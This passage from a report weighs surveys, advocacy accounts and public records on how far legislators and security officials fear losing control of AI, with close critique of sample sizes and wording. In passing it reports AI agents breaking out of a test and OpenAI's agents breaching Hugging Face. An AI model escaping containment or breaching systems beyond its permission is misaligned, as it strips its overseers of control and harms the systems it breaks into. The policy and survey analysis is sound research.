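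Orpheus16, who had discussed AI risk with congressional staff in 2023, gave a more encouraging report in a comment on leticiagarcia's post. By mid-2025 he was increasingly meeting policymakers who understood the problem at least a bit and whose confusion was more about what to do. He thought explaining how loss of control sets AI apart from other dangerous technologies mattered more than convincing them that AI carries big risks. He and Mass_Driver may have met different people, since an advocate who seeks out offices already working on AI will find better-informed staff.

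Constituents can get a less welcoming response than professional advocates do. In a comment on García Martínez's second post, one constituent described an MP who didn't seem to care about the subject and whose office sometimes sent only an automated reply or a sympathetic but noncommittal letter. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits those emails alone with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent.

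## What do surveys of legislators and their staff find?

Advocates mostly learn about the legislators who agree to meet them, but a survey can also reach the others. Since 2022 several organisations have surveyed British MPs, congressional aides and American local officials about AI, but none has published a result on whether respondents think people might lose control of it.

### British MPs in 2023

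Only one of these surveys has a good claim to represent a national legislature, and it is more than three years old. YouGov questioned 108 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), the sample was representative of the make-up of the House of Commons at the time. Of the MPs surveyed, 44 percent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

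In *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, Carter reported for the news site DIGIT that only 6 percent of the MPs surveyed thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, while 69 percent lacked confidence in them. Forty-five percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 22 percent disagreed. In rolling out AI, 60 percent said they put safety first, and 14 percent put innovation and growth first.

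That 60 percent is the published result closest to loss of control, but it isn't very close, because an MP could put safety first while thinking of driverless cars or faulty medical software. The more specific questions were about everyday uses. Carter reported in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 67 percent of MPs were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 percent with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums, while 57 percent were comfortable with AI filtering their emails for spam or fraud. Only 9 percent expected AI's impact to be fairly distributed across society.

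The optimism figure doesn't measure concern about loss of control either. An MP could expect AI to transform cancer treatment, call himself an optimist and still think there was a one in ten chance of people losing control of it.

Appraise may not have wanted to ask about loss-of-control scenarios. One of its founders, James Boyd-Wallis, complained of "scaremongering" and warned against focusing too much on "long-term fear factors", according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*. The timing could also explain the omission, because the Center for AI Safety didn't publish its statement on extinction until the end of that month.

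### How precise a survey of 108 MPs can be

If YouGov had picked its 108 MPs at random, a result near 50 percent would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 108), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 times that, or ±9.4 points.

That margin assumes a very large population, but YouGov surveyed 108 of only 650 MPs, about one in six, so the sampling error is smaller. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √((650 − 108) ÷ (650 − 1)), or about 0.91, which gives ±8.6 points.

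So the true share of optimists could have been from about 35 to 53 percent. Optimists probably outnumbered pessimists, who made up 27 percent, because the gap between them was 17 points, with a margin of error of about ±14. But the gap between MPs who disliked the idea of AI moderating harmful content (38 percent) and those who liked it (30 percent) was too small to show which group was larger.

The results for each party are much less precise. UKTN described Labour MPs as even more sceptical of regulators than Conservatives, because 6 percent of them had confidence in regulators compared with 7 percent of Conservatives. If the sample matched the parties' seats, those percentages represent about two Labour MPs and four Conservatives.

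These margins also flatter the survey a little, because MPs chose whether to answer.

### No later poll of MPs

The July 2024 general election replaced about half of the House of Commons, so the Appraise survey is now mainly of historical interest. Even the MPs who kept their seats may have changed their minds since the breach at Hugging Face.

YouGov, Savanta and Ipsos appear to have published no later poll of MPs on AI risk. It is still possible to survey MPs, as researchers got answers from 103 of those elected in 2024 for a comparison with public opinion. Pollsters also question MPs for private clients, so there may be unpublished results. The best recent evidence on MPs' views is ControlAI's list of signatories, which covers only about 7 percent of MPs.

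### American local officials

The most carefully documented survey is of American town and county officials. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 officials in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a different 504 a year later. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys elected officials, drew both samples at random from officials serving places with more than 1,000 residents.

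The researchers asked what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years, 83 percent of those who answered expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation and 64 percent worse data security. Fifty-six percent thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. But 62 percent expected AI to increase innovation in the United States.

The researchers did not include loss of control among the 17 effects they asked about. None of the 15 policies they listed, which ranged from retraining workers to taxing robots, involved licensing, pausing or shutting down advanced AI. The closest was regulation to ensure that "deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair", which 72 percent of those who rated it thought would benefit the country. Read literally, that policy covers only deployed systems, so, like Alex Sobel's kill switch, it would probably not apply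 to a model that escapes during testing. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official only five of the 15 policies, so only about 340 people rated this one.

One result hints at a worry that wasn't on the list. The researchers also asked about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37 percent of the officials expected it to be positive and 35 percent negative. A year later, 22 percent expected it to be positive and 55 percent negative. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what officials expected for any of the 17 specific effects. Some officials may have begun to fear something the researchers hadn't asked about, possibly loss of control. Or the news may have made them more pessimistic in general. The researchers also used the question about AI's overall effect in an experiment, so what officials read beforehand may have influenced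 their answers.

Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two years. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

We can't use these officials as stand-ins for Congress. Most of them thought their local governments were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to do so. A township supervisor who supports federal regulation doesn't have to vote for it against her party's leaders or explain herself to an AI company's lobbyists, and she hasn't sat through congressional hearings on AI. Hatz and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for state or federal policymakers, and suggest that future studies could cover both groups.

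The survey may still help interpret what Congress does. Its Democratic and Republican respondents expected AI to have broadly similar effects but disagreed much more over policy. If the same is true in Congress, a Republican's vote against an AI bill would be poor evidence that he thinks AI is safe.

### Congressional aides

Surveys of congressional aides give a closer view of Congress, but most cover who should regulate AI rather than what people fear from it. In a poll of congressional staff by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57 percent wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules and 37 percent wanted only federal regulation. State-only regulation and regulation by presidential order got 3 percent each. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a series for congressional staff, reported that the parties hardly differed, although 77 percent of Republican women favoured the combination.

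HillFaith does not report how many people responded or when the poll took place. It must have taken place by early February 2026, when IFS's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) drew attention to it. IFS, a family policy think tank, noted that Congress has about 12,000 aides with an average age of 27.

Someone worried about loss of control could have given either of the main answers. They might want only federal rules, because one strong regulator could oversee every developer, or state rules as well, because Congress had passed nothing.

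Another Capitol Pulse poll found that large majorities of both Republican aides (77 percent) and Democratic aides (96 percent) wanted government rather than private industry to regulate AI, according to HillFaith. HillFaith averaged these two results to get an overall figure of 86 percent, which works only if equal numbers of each responded. They probably didn't, because the article also gives 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger ones, and the overall figure should fall between those two. If all these numbers are right, at least 58 percent of the respondents worked for Democrats. It is unclear from the reports which risks the aides had in mind. In a third poll, 63 percent of aides opposed the government owning stakes in AI companies, HillFaith reported.

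Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, surveys more senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Its survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, asked aides how important it was to the member they worked for that Congress prioritise legislation on "the potential risks associated with artificial intelligence (AI) development". This is the question that comes nearest to measuring how much members prioritise AI risk. Sixty-three percent of aides said it was important (71 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans), and 14 percent said it was unimportant.

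The slides give no date or sample size, but the other bills they mention suggest 2023 or early 2024. The aides were answering for their members, and the question did not make them choose between issues, so a member could consider dozens of them important. Only 13 percent of the aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, while 82 percent expected it to reauthorise the Federal Aviation Administration.

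Later editions dropped the question about risk, as far as the published results show. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), the research firm LSG surveyed 85 senior aides online, 41 from Democratic offices and 44 from Republican offices. The full questionnaire covers topics including the government shutdown, the economy, the midterm elections and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's next move. Its only question directly about AI was whether Congress would override state AI rules in 2026, and 25 percent of the aides thought this was likely. That question was also the only one on AI regulation in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025), a review of that year's surveys.

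In April 2026, 11 percent of senior aides expected Congress to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). That was close to the earlier 13 percent, though the questions differed slightly. The aides' pessimism looks justified so far, but they were making a forecast, and an aide whose boss badly wanted an AI safety law could have given the same answer as one whose boss opposed it.

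### Federal policymakers in 2026

Penta Group, a consulting firm, ran the largest survey, questioning 2,060 people between 3 February and 20 April 2026. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) describes them as federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, along with "key opinion formers". Congress has only 535 voting members, so they made up at most 26 percent of the sample.

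Penta asked which areas most needed additional federal regulation and let respondents choose three. AI came first, with 51 percent, ahead of cryptocurrencies (34 percent), healthcare costs (27 percent) and firearms (19 percent). This is better evidence of priority than Punchbowl's question, because respondents who chose AI had to leave something else out. But it covers only the need for regulation, and a respondent could think AI needs new rules more than healthcare does and still spend their time on healthcare. The AI category also includes issues other than loss of control, such as deepfakes and chatbots for children.

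Penta finished this survey three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the concern it measured about loss of control could not have been a response to that breach.

In the same survey, six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day, and 27 percent said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69 to 57 percent) and less likely to avoid it altogether (5 to 13 percent). Most of these respondents are clearly more familiar with AI than the parliamentarians García Martínez met in London, but using a chatbot to draft memos doesn't teach them how AI systems might escape control.

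Members of Congress answered one survey themselves. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed using the annual defence bill to block state AI laws. Its reasons included inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and teenagers' suicides, but not loss of control. The caucus adopted this opposition as its official position, which makes it a firmer commitment than an anonymous answer, but the caucus represents only one wing of one party.

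### What no one has asked national legislators

Other surveys cover people who work on policy but aren't legislators. CIO Dive reported that more than four in five of the 301 public policy professionals surveyed by Povaddo, a research firm, wanted more AI regulation. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey that did cover losing control of advanced AI.

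| Survey | Who answered | Closest question to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Appraise, 2023 | 108 MPs | Whether they put safety or innovation first |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 1,028 US local officials | Whether rules to keep deployed AI safe, robust and fair would help the country |
| Capitol Pulse, by early 2026 | Congressional aides, number unknown | Who should regulate AI |
| Punchbowl News, probably 2023 or early 2024 | Senior congressional aides, number unknown | Whether laws on AI's risks matter to their member |
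| Penta Group, 2026 | 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and opinion formers | Which areas most need federal regulation |

An MP who had never heard of loss of control and one who lay awake over it could have given identical answers to Appraise. No representative survey of MPs or members of Congress appears to have asked any of the following:

- Have you heard or read about the possibility that people could lose control of AI?
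- How likely do you think that is in the next 20 years?
- Where would you rank it against immigration, the cost of housing and your other concerns?
- Would you vote to let the government halt the training of a dangerous AI system if your party's leaders were against it?

A pollster would have to define "lose control" before asking the second question, and it would help to ask separately about a sudden escape and a gradual handover.

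## What do US national security practitioners say in a survey?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people with expertise in national security to estimate the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33 percent. However, few respondents had worked in Congress, and IST found them through professional contacts. They may also have had quite different events in mind.

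### How IST ran the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wanted to learn what policymakers thought of a catastrophic loss of control and how much risk they would accept for the benefits of advanced AI (*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, 2025). It took the idea from Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to carry on.

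*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by IST, which drafted and tested the questions with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four authors work. IST sent 350 invitations to people in its professional networks and to others they suggested (snowball recruitment). Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, or 32 percent of those invited. It had more than 70 questions, some of them optional, and was meant to take 30 to 50 minutes. IST offered $150 to each person who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the others online.

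The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI policy group, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. In October 2025, FLI also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. FLI therefore had an interest in the survey finding that officials were worried. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and some of the results do not help FLI's case, such as the low odds most respondents gave to extinction. FLI is more likely to have influenced which questions IST asked and which answers it publicised.

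### Who answered

About 97 respondents (87 percent) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how many were still serving, but one of them, Bridget Williams, said at the launch that many were, according to Mauro.

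Among respondents with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Department of Defense, 36 percent at the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Another 17 percent, about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress, a category that combines members, their staff and the agencies that support them. The report does not give this group's answers separately, and the group is too small to tell us much about Congress.

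The respondents also paid far more attention to AI than most officials do. Ninety-three percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials whose work has little to do with AI were unlikely to be invited, and even less likely to spend 40 minutes answering the survey.

### How likely they thought loss of control was

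Eighty-seven percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. About a quarter put the chance at 15 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 75 percent or more. The median was 33 percent, but relatively few respondents gave an answer near it because the answers clustered towards the two ends.

The Institute for Security and Technology misreported its own result in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". The 33 percent was the median probability, so half the respondents gave that probability or higher, and someone who gives a one in three chance expects the event not to happen. The share who thought it more likely than not must be between a quarter and a half. At the launch, Mauro reports, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, described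 respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, which is true of perhaps a quarter of them.

The trade press was more careful. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, claimed only that dozens of officials put the odds of losing control at 10 percent or more, which the figures support. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 gave odds of at least 10 percent and about 97 had worked in government, so at least about 83 people were in both groups. The news site Cybersecurity Dive led instead with slow responses and weak legal frameworks, which respondents named as the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats.

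Respondents thought mass death much less likely. When IST asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, 40 percent gave it at least a 5 percent chance and 26 percent at least a 10 percent chance. Most put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

### What "outside human control" may have meant

Suppose a respondent gave a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control and a 3 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If losing control were the only way AI could cause such a catastrophe, her answers would imply that about one in eleven losses of control would lead to one. The fraction she has in mind must be lower, because a terrorist could also cause the catastrophe with an AI-designed pathogen, and the question about catastrophe covers 14 more years than the question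 about control.

The report describes the question as being about AI that "operates outside human control". The press release adds "with no way to regain it", which would make the question close to the definition of loss of control used by Bengio and colleagues. If respondents saw those extra words, the median respondent gave a one in three chance to a permanent loss of control that would probably kill few people. That view is coherent, because a gradual handover could leave people comfortable but no longer in charge. Some respondents described losing control this way, including one who worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about human skills withering as a result.

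Others may have been thinking of temporary escapes. An agent that breaks out of a test and operates on the internet for a weekend is outside human control until someone stops it. Stix and colleagues would class many such events as deviations or bounded losses of control. A respondent who read the question this way could reasonably have answered 90 percent without being especially worried about humanity's future.

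A military officer might have thought of weapons such as a drone that picks its own targets, which operates outside human control because a commander decided that it should. Respondents' top concern about military AI, ranked among their top three by 62 percent, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Commanders could lose control this way even if every system did what its designers intended.

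Respondents' median forecast was 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and 2038 for the move to superintelligence. The question about control covered a ten-year period ending in 2036, so many respondents seem to have thought that people could lose control of systems that were not yet superintelligent. This fits the milder readings somewhat better.

The answers may have clustered at both ends because respondents understood "loss of control" differently, or because they disagreed about how likely the same event was. IST could test this with its existing data by checking whether the people who gave 75 percent or more for loss of control also gave high odds of catastrophe. If most of them put catastrophe below 1 percent, they probably had something mild or gradual in mind.

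Some respondents also struggled with probabilities. For each forecast of AI progress, IST asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the event. Nineteen people, about one in six, gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2030. IST reordered two sets of answers that people had apparently entered backwards and dropped the early and late dates given by the other 17. The question about control was easier because it asked for only one number, but we still shouldn't read much into the difference between 25 and 33 percent.

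The 42 people who chose to complete the cybersecurity section answered a separate, more precise question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident that operators could, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. The report discusses this result among its key findings without mentioning there that only 42 people answered the question.

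### How they ranked it against other threats

IST also asked respondents to rank their top three AI threats to US national security. The four most common choices were:

| Threat | Share ranking it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% |

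The last of these is the closest to loss of control. Since 87 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control, at least about half the sample must have done so without putting the ceding of agency in their top three. They resemble Ruth Calder, the hypothetical congresswoman, in the year she believed in the danger but ranked it eighth.

There are other possible explanations. Someone who fears a sudden escape might not describe it as gradually ceding agency. National security officials spend their careers studying adversaries, so it is natural for them to think first of what China or a terrorist group might do with AI. Respondents can also rank a threat below misuse and still consider it serious. In written answers, a small group insisted that the government underrates misalignment and loss of control and has no procedure for acting on a warning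 sign. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

Respondents' policy preferences suggest they want people to keep control in particular areas. Ninety-six percent agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, 67 percent wanted to rule out autonomous cyber operations, and 56 percent wanted to rule out lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Only 10 percent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous as the kind of AI developers should prioritise. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to express these preferences, so the answers are weak evidence of commitment, even from those who still held office.

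The practitioners surveyed were most confident in testing AI models as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, and least confident in international coordination. Someone with those views might accept the danger that ControlAI describes and still doubt that its proposed worldwide ban on superintelligence would work.

### Doubts about AGI, and the split over speed and safety

A minority of respondents thought AGI and superintelligence were the wrong terms for discussing the problem. One wrote that they were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Others suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment, and some of the UK parliamentarians García Martínez briefed had a similar suspicion. Twenty respondents (18 percent) thought AI would never advance from human level to superintelligence.

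People with these doubts may still worry about control of AI. Several respondents complained that current systems make things up and fail badly in national security work. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may worry more about a general who relies on it, and could have given a high probability of AI operating outside human control for that reason.

Respondents were also divided over how to balance the speed of AI development against safety:

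| Preference | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean towards speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean towards safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the responses as slightly skewed towards caution. Safety led speed by 32 percent to 29, a difference of only three or four people, although six times as many respondents strongly prioritised safety as strongly prioritised speed. But thinking that loss of control was a real possibility did not lead most respondents to prefer slowing down.

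### What the 61 percent figure means

IST gave the most publicity to its finding that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. It calculated this from two questions, one on how likely a catastrophe was by 2050 and one on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

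| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Below | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to both questions | 55 | n/a | 50% |

Thirty-four people, or 31 percent of the full sample, put the risk at or above their own limit. Fewer than half of the 56 put it clearly above. Respondents chose from ranges such as 1 to 5 percent, so the nine people in the middle group could have been on either side of their limit. For example, one of them might have thought the risk was 2 percent and been willing to accept 4 percent.

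The report describes this result inconsistently. Its executive summary correctly says "at or above" and limits the claim to people who answered both questions. But its discussion of key findings says that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their limit, and a heading in an appendix says much the same. The press release gives the 61 percent without mentioning that it is based on 56 people. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described the result as being about humans losing control of AI, although the question covered catastrophes from any use of AI, including a deliberate attack.

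The figure also reflects respondents' tolerance for risk as much as their estimates of the danger. For example, someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent but would accept no more than 0.5 percent counts towards the 61 percent, while someone who puts it at 8 percent but would accept 20 percent does not. A limit of 0.5 percent is not unusual, since 35 percent of respondents set theirs below 1 percent.

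We know less about the other 55 people. When asked about acceptable risk, 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name a limit, or about 27 people if everyone answered. The rest presumably skipped one of the questions or declined to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They may have been less worried than the 56, or more reluctant to put numbers on something so uncertain.

Even a random sample of 56 respondents from a large group would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, too wide to show whether a majority of that group agreed. These respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

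### How far to trust the sample

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the survey's main weakness, which is that its sample is not representative and probably contains too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue. Everyone in the sample was based in the United States. They also note that all respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored the threats listed first, and that the 16 people who answered in interviews may have given more socially acceptable answers.

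The researchers doubt that the interviews affected the overall results, and they are right about the main finding. Even if all 16 interviewees had given at least a 10 percent chance of AI operating outside human control, removing them would leave the share among the other 95 respondents at about 85 percent. The 61 percent figure could change more. In the most extreme case, where all 16 were among the 34 people at or above their limit, removing them would cut it to 45 percent.

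In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that IST chose the sample size to ensure that the respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". This is a weaker argument, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias in who takes part. Even a thousand people from the same networks would probably lean the same way.

The authors' better argument is that these people matter because they write threat assessments, respond to threats and sit on the working groups that coordinate policy between departments. They would therefore be among the first to act on a warning about AI. They are also hard to survey, and Williams said the Forecasting Research Institute had struggled to reach this group before. The authors add that respondents' forecasts of AI progress are close to those of professional forecasters. That might be because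 both groups had recognised the same trend, or because the respondents had read the professionals' forecasts.

Even if all 239 people who didn't reply would have put the chance of AI operating outside human control below 10 percent, the 97 who put it at 10 percent or more would still be 28 percent of everyone IST invited. Serious concern about control is therefore fairly common among the experienced officials and experts in these networks. The survey cannot show how common it is in the Pentagon or the State Department as a whole.

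The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. IST began collecting them soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, which may have made respondents more worried, and several said that their forecasts had shortened in recent months. It stopped on 15 July, before companies disclosed that month's incidents, including the breach at Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. IST could check by asking the same people the same questions again. Much of the selection bias would be the same both times, so the change in their answers would be easier to trust than either set alone.

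## Why do impressions, public records and surveys give different pictures?

In IST's survey, 87 percent of national security practitioners saw at least a one in ten chance of AI operating outside human control, yet no bill in Congress aimed at the problem had more than 12 known sponsors. Both figures can be right, because the survey measured how likely practitioners thought the problem was, while the sponsor counts measure how many members of Congress formally backed a bill to address it.

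In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, ten already think people could lose control of AI. Another 30 have never considered it but would be convinced if someone explained it, and the other 60 would not be. Four of the ten believers mention the danger in speeches, so a search of the official record finds that 4 percent of members have raised it. A campaigner invites everyone to a briefing and 20 accept: six believers, nine persuadable members and five others. Fifteen of the 20 leave convinced, and the campaigner reports a success rate of 75 percent. Then a pollster asks whether the risks of AI need new laws. Forty members reply and 26 (65 percent) say yes, many with deepfakes in mind. Nobody lied or miscounted, but none of the three figures matches the share of members who believed in the danger, which was 10 percent before the briefing and 19 percent afterwards.

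### How the three kinds of evidence compare

| | Public record | Advocates' reports | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Only occasional glimpses | 80–85% of UK parliamentarians briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI | 23% of MPs in 2023 felt they understood what AI would mean for society |
| Belief | 14 of the 20 peers in two Lords debates treated loss of control as a serious risk | About half of those ControlAI met signed | No published result for legislators; median of 33% among IST's practitioners |
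| Priority | A few clear cases, such as Sanders, Casar and Burnham | Most MPs had not met ControlAI | 39% of IST's practitioners put humans ceding agency to AI in their top three threats |
| Action | Several bills, no law by early December 2026 | 125 signatures, then a letter from over 70 MPs and peers backing a ban | Stated preferences only |

The sources agree most on how much people knew about AI. García Martínez in London, YouGov's poll of MPs and the survey of American local officials all suggest that most of the people they reached knew little about it. García Martínez was giving her impression, and the surveys asked people to judge their own understanding, but these are different weaknesses, so the three sources are unlikely to agree by accident. The agreement mostly concerns the years before the breach at Hugging Face, and it doesn't extend to IST's practitioners, most of whom worked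 on AI.

The figures for belief in loss-of-control scenarios can't be compared because they were gathered in different ways. ControlAI's figures come from people who had just heard its case, and those from the Lords cover only peers who chose to speak. Only IST asked for a probability, and few of its respondents had worked in Congress.

Impressions, public records and surveys provide little evidence of how highly policymakers prioritise AI loss of control, though they roughly agree. Some politicians have put AI control at the top of their agenda, but nothing suggests that most legislators have. The public record is by far the best guide to what policymakers have done about it.

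### Who accepts a meeting or a questionnaire

Meetings and questionnaires both over-represent legislators who already care about AI, and the distortion can be large. Suppose 20 percent of a legislature worries about loss of control, and 21 percent of the worried members answer a survey but only 7 percent of the others do. The overall response rate is then about 10 percent, and 43 percent of the answers come from worried members.

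A 10 percent response rate is realistic for a survey of congressional staff. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes invited the most senior policy aides in every congressional office to take a survey for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). Of those invited, 9.6 percent responded (101 aides from 91 offices). Some offices had a policy against taking part in surveys, although some aides made an exception because this one was academic and confidential.

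The 101 aides resembled senior aides as a whole in most of the ways the researchers could check. The largest difference was that 54 percent worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent of all senior aides. This resemblance is more reassuring for a survey about gun control, health care and the minimum wage, which every office has to deal with, than it would be for one about AI. Researchers can adjust for party, but no directory lists which aides worry about losing control of AI, so they couldn't check or correct for whether those aides were more likely to respond.

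A low response rate matters less when a survey measures how people react to information. Jessee (2024), in *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents*, compared eager and reluctant participants in 50 survey experiments and found broadly similar effects in both groups. The participants weren't legislators, but the results suggest that a survey with a low response rate might measure fairly well how far a briefing changes minds, even if it can't measure how many people were worried beforehand.

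### Politeness to visitors and fear of ridicule

A polite legislator may exaggerate her worry to a campaigner, who may also overestimate how much she agrees with him. The political scientist Alexander Furnas finds that unelected elites, from government officials to lobbyists, overestimate how much the public agrees with them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024). His finding concerns elites' views of the public, but a campaigner might misread a legislator in the same way, for example by taking "that's very worrying" for agreement when she only meant to be kind.

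Fear of ridicule, by contrast, can make policymakers seem less worried than they are. It mostly distorts the public record, because Hansard looks the same whether a member is hiding her worry or has never thought about the subject. This fear has probably weakened since real AI agents broke out of a test, so some of the recent rise in speeches may come from people who were already worried.

Anonymity should reduce both errors. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) found that elites were more likely to take part in the research when assured of anonymity. But a nervous politician may still doubt that promise. Researchers can address this by asking a question in a way that prevents even them from knowing what any one person answered.

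In a list experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them. If the average is 1.5 for the short list and 1.95 for the long one, the difference implies that about 45 percent of people counted the sensitive statement.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used this method to ask aides whether they had ever changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. About 45 percent had. The estimate is imprecise because there were only about a hundred respondents, but it is very unlikely that so many aides would have admitted this if asked directly. The same method could estimate how many MPs privately think AI might cause human extinction.

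### Answers given straight after a briefing

ControlAI asks legislators for a signature at the end of a one-sided briefing, when the case for worrying is freshest in their minds. The number of signatures probably overstates how many of them will still be convinced a few months later.

What politicians say at public hearings can also depend on who testifies. The four members of the House committee on China who raised loss of control in June 2025 might not have done so if the witnesses had talked only about chip exports. The UK human rights committee, by contrast, heard Yampolskiy alongside a more sceptical witness, Mollick.

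Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, found few significant differences between how political elites in general and ordinary people respond in experiments. This is relevant to whether legislators, who hear from persuasive people all day, might be harder to sway than the public. Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and elites (politicians, civil servants, military officers and so on). In each, researchers randomly varied what participants read or saw and measured how their answers changed. The two groups reacted significantly differently in 39 of 162 comparisons. With that many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, and after Kertzer corrected for this, only 19 remained (12 percent).

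Guntermann and Lenz (2022) rechecked this result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 comparisons that were placebos, weren't political or didn't belong for other reasons, and combined similar ones. The share of comparisons with a significant difference rose to 23 percent, but Kertzer's main claim still held.

But very few of the experiments clearly changed anybody's answers. The effect on the public was significant in only 28 cases, and the effect on elites in only 30. Two groups that both ignore a piece of information will look alike, even if they would respond differently to a persuasive one. In 12 of the 28 cases where the public did respond, the elites' response was significantly different.

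So legislators may be about as easy to persuade as anyone else, but these studies are inconclusive. Finding out how long a briefing's effect lasts would be easier. ControlAI could ask its signatories the same questions six months later, preferably through an interviewer they don't know.

### Aides who answer for members

An aide who completes a survey for a legislator has to guess some of the answers, and those guesses may be wrong even though aides work with their members every day. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that senior aides guessed badly about their members' constituents, whom they are also supposed to know well.

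The aides estimated what percentage of people in their district or state would support each of five policies, and the researchers compared their answers with estimates from large public surveys. Ninety-one percent of aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The aides' own opinions seem to have influenced their guesses. Every Democratic aide underestimated how many constituents wanted to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated the number.

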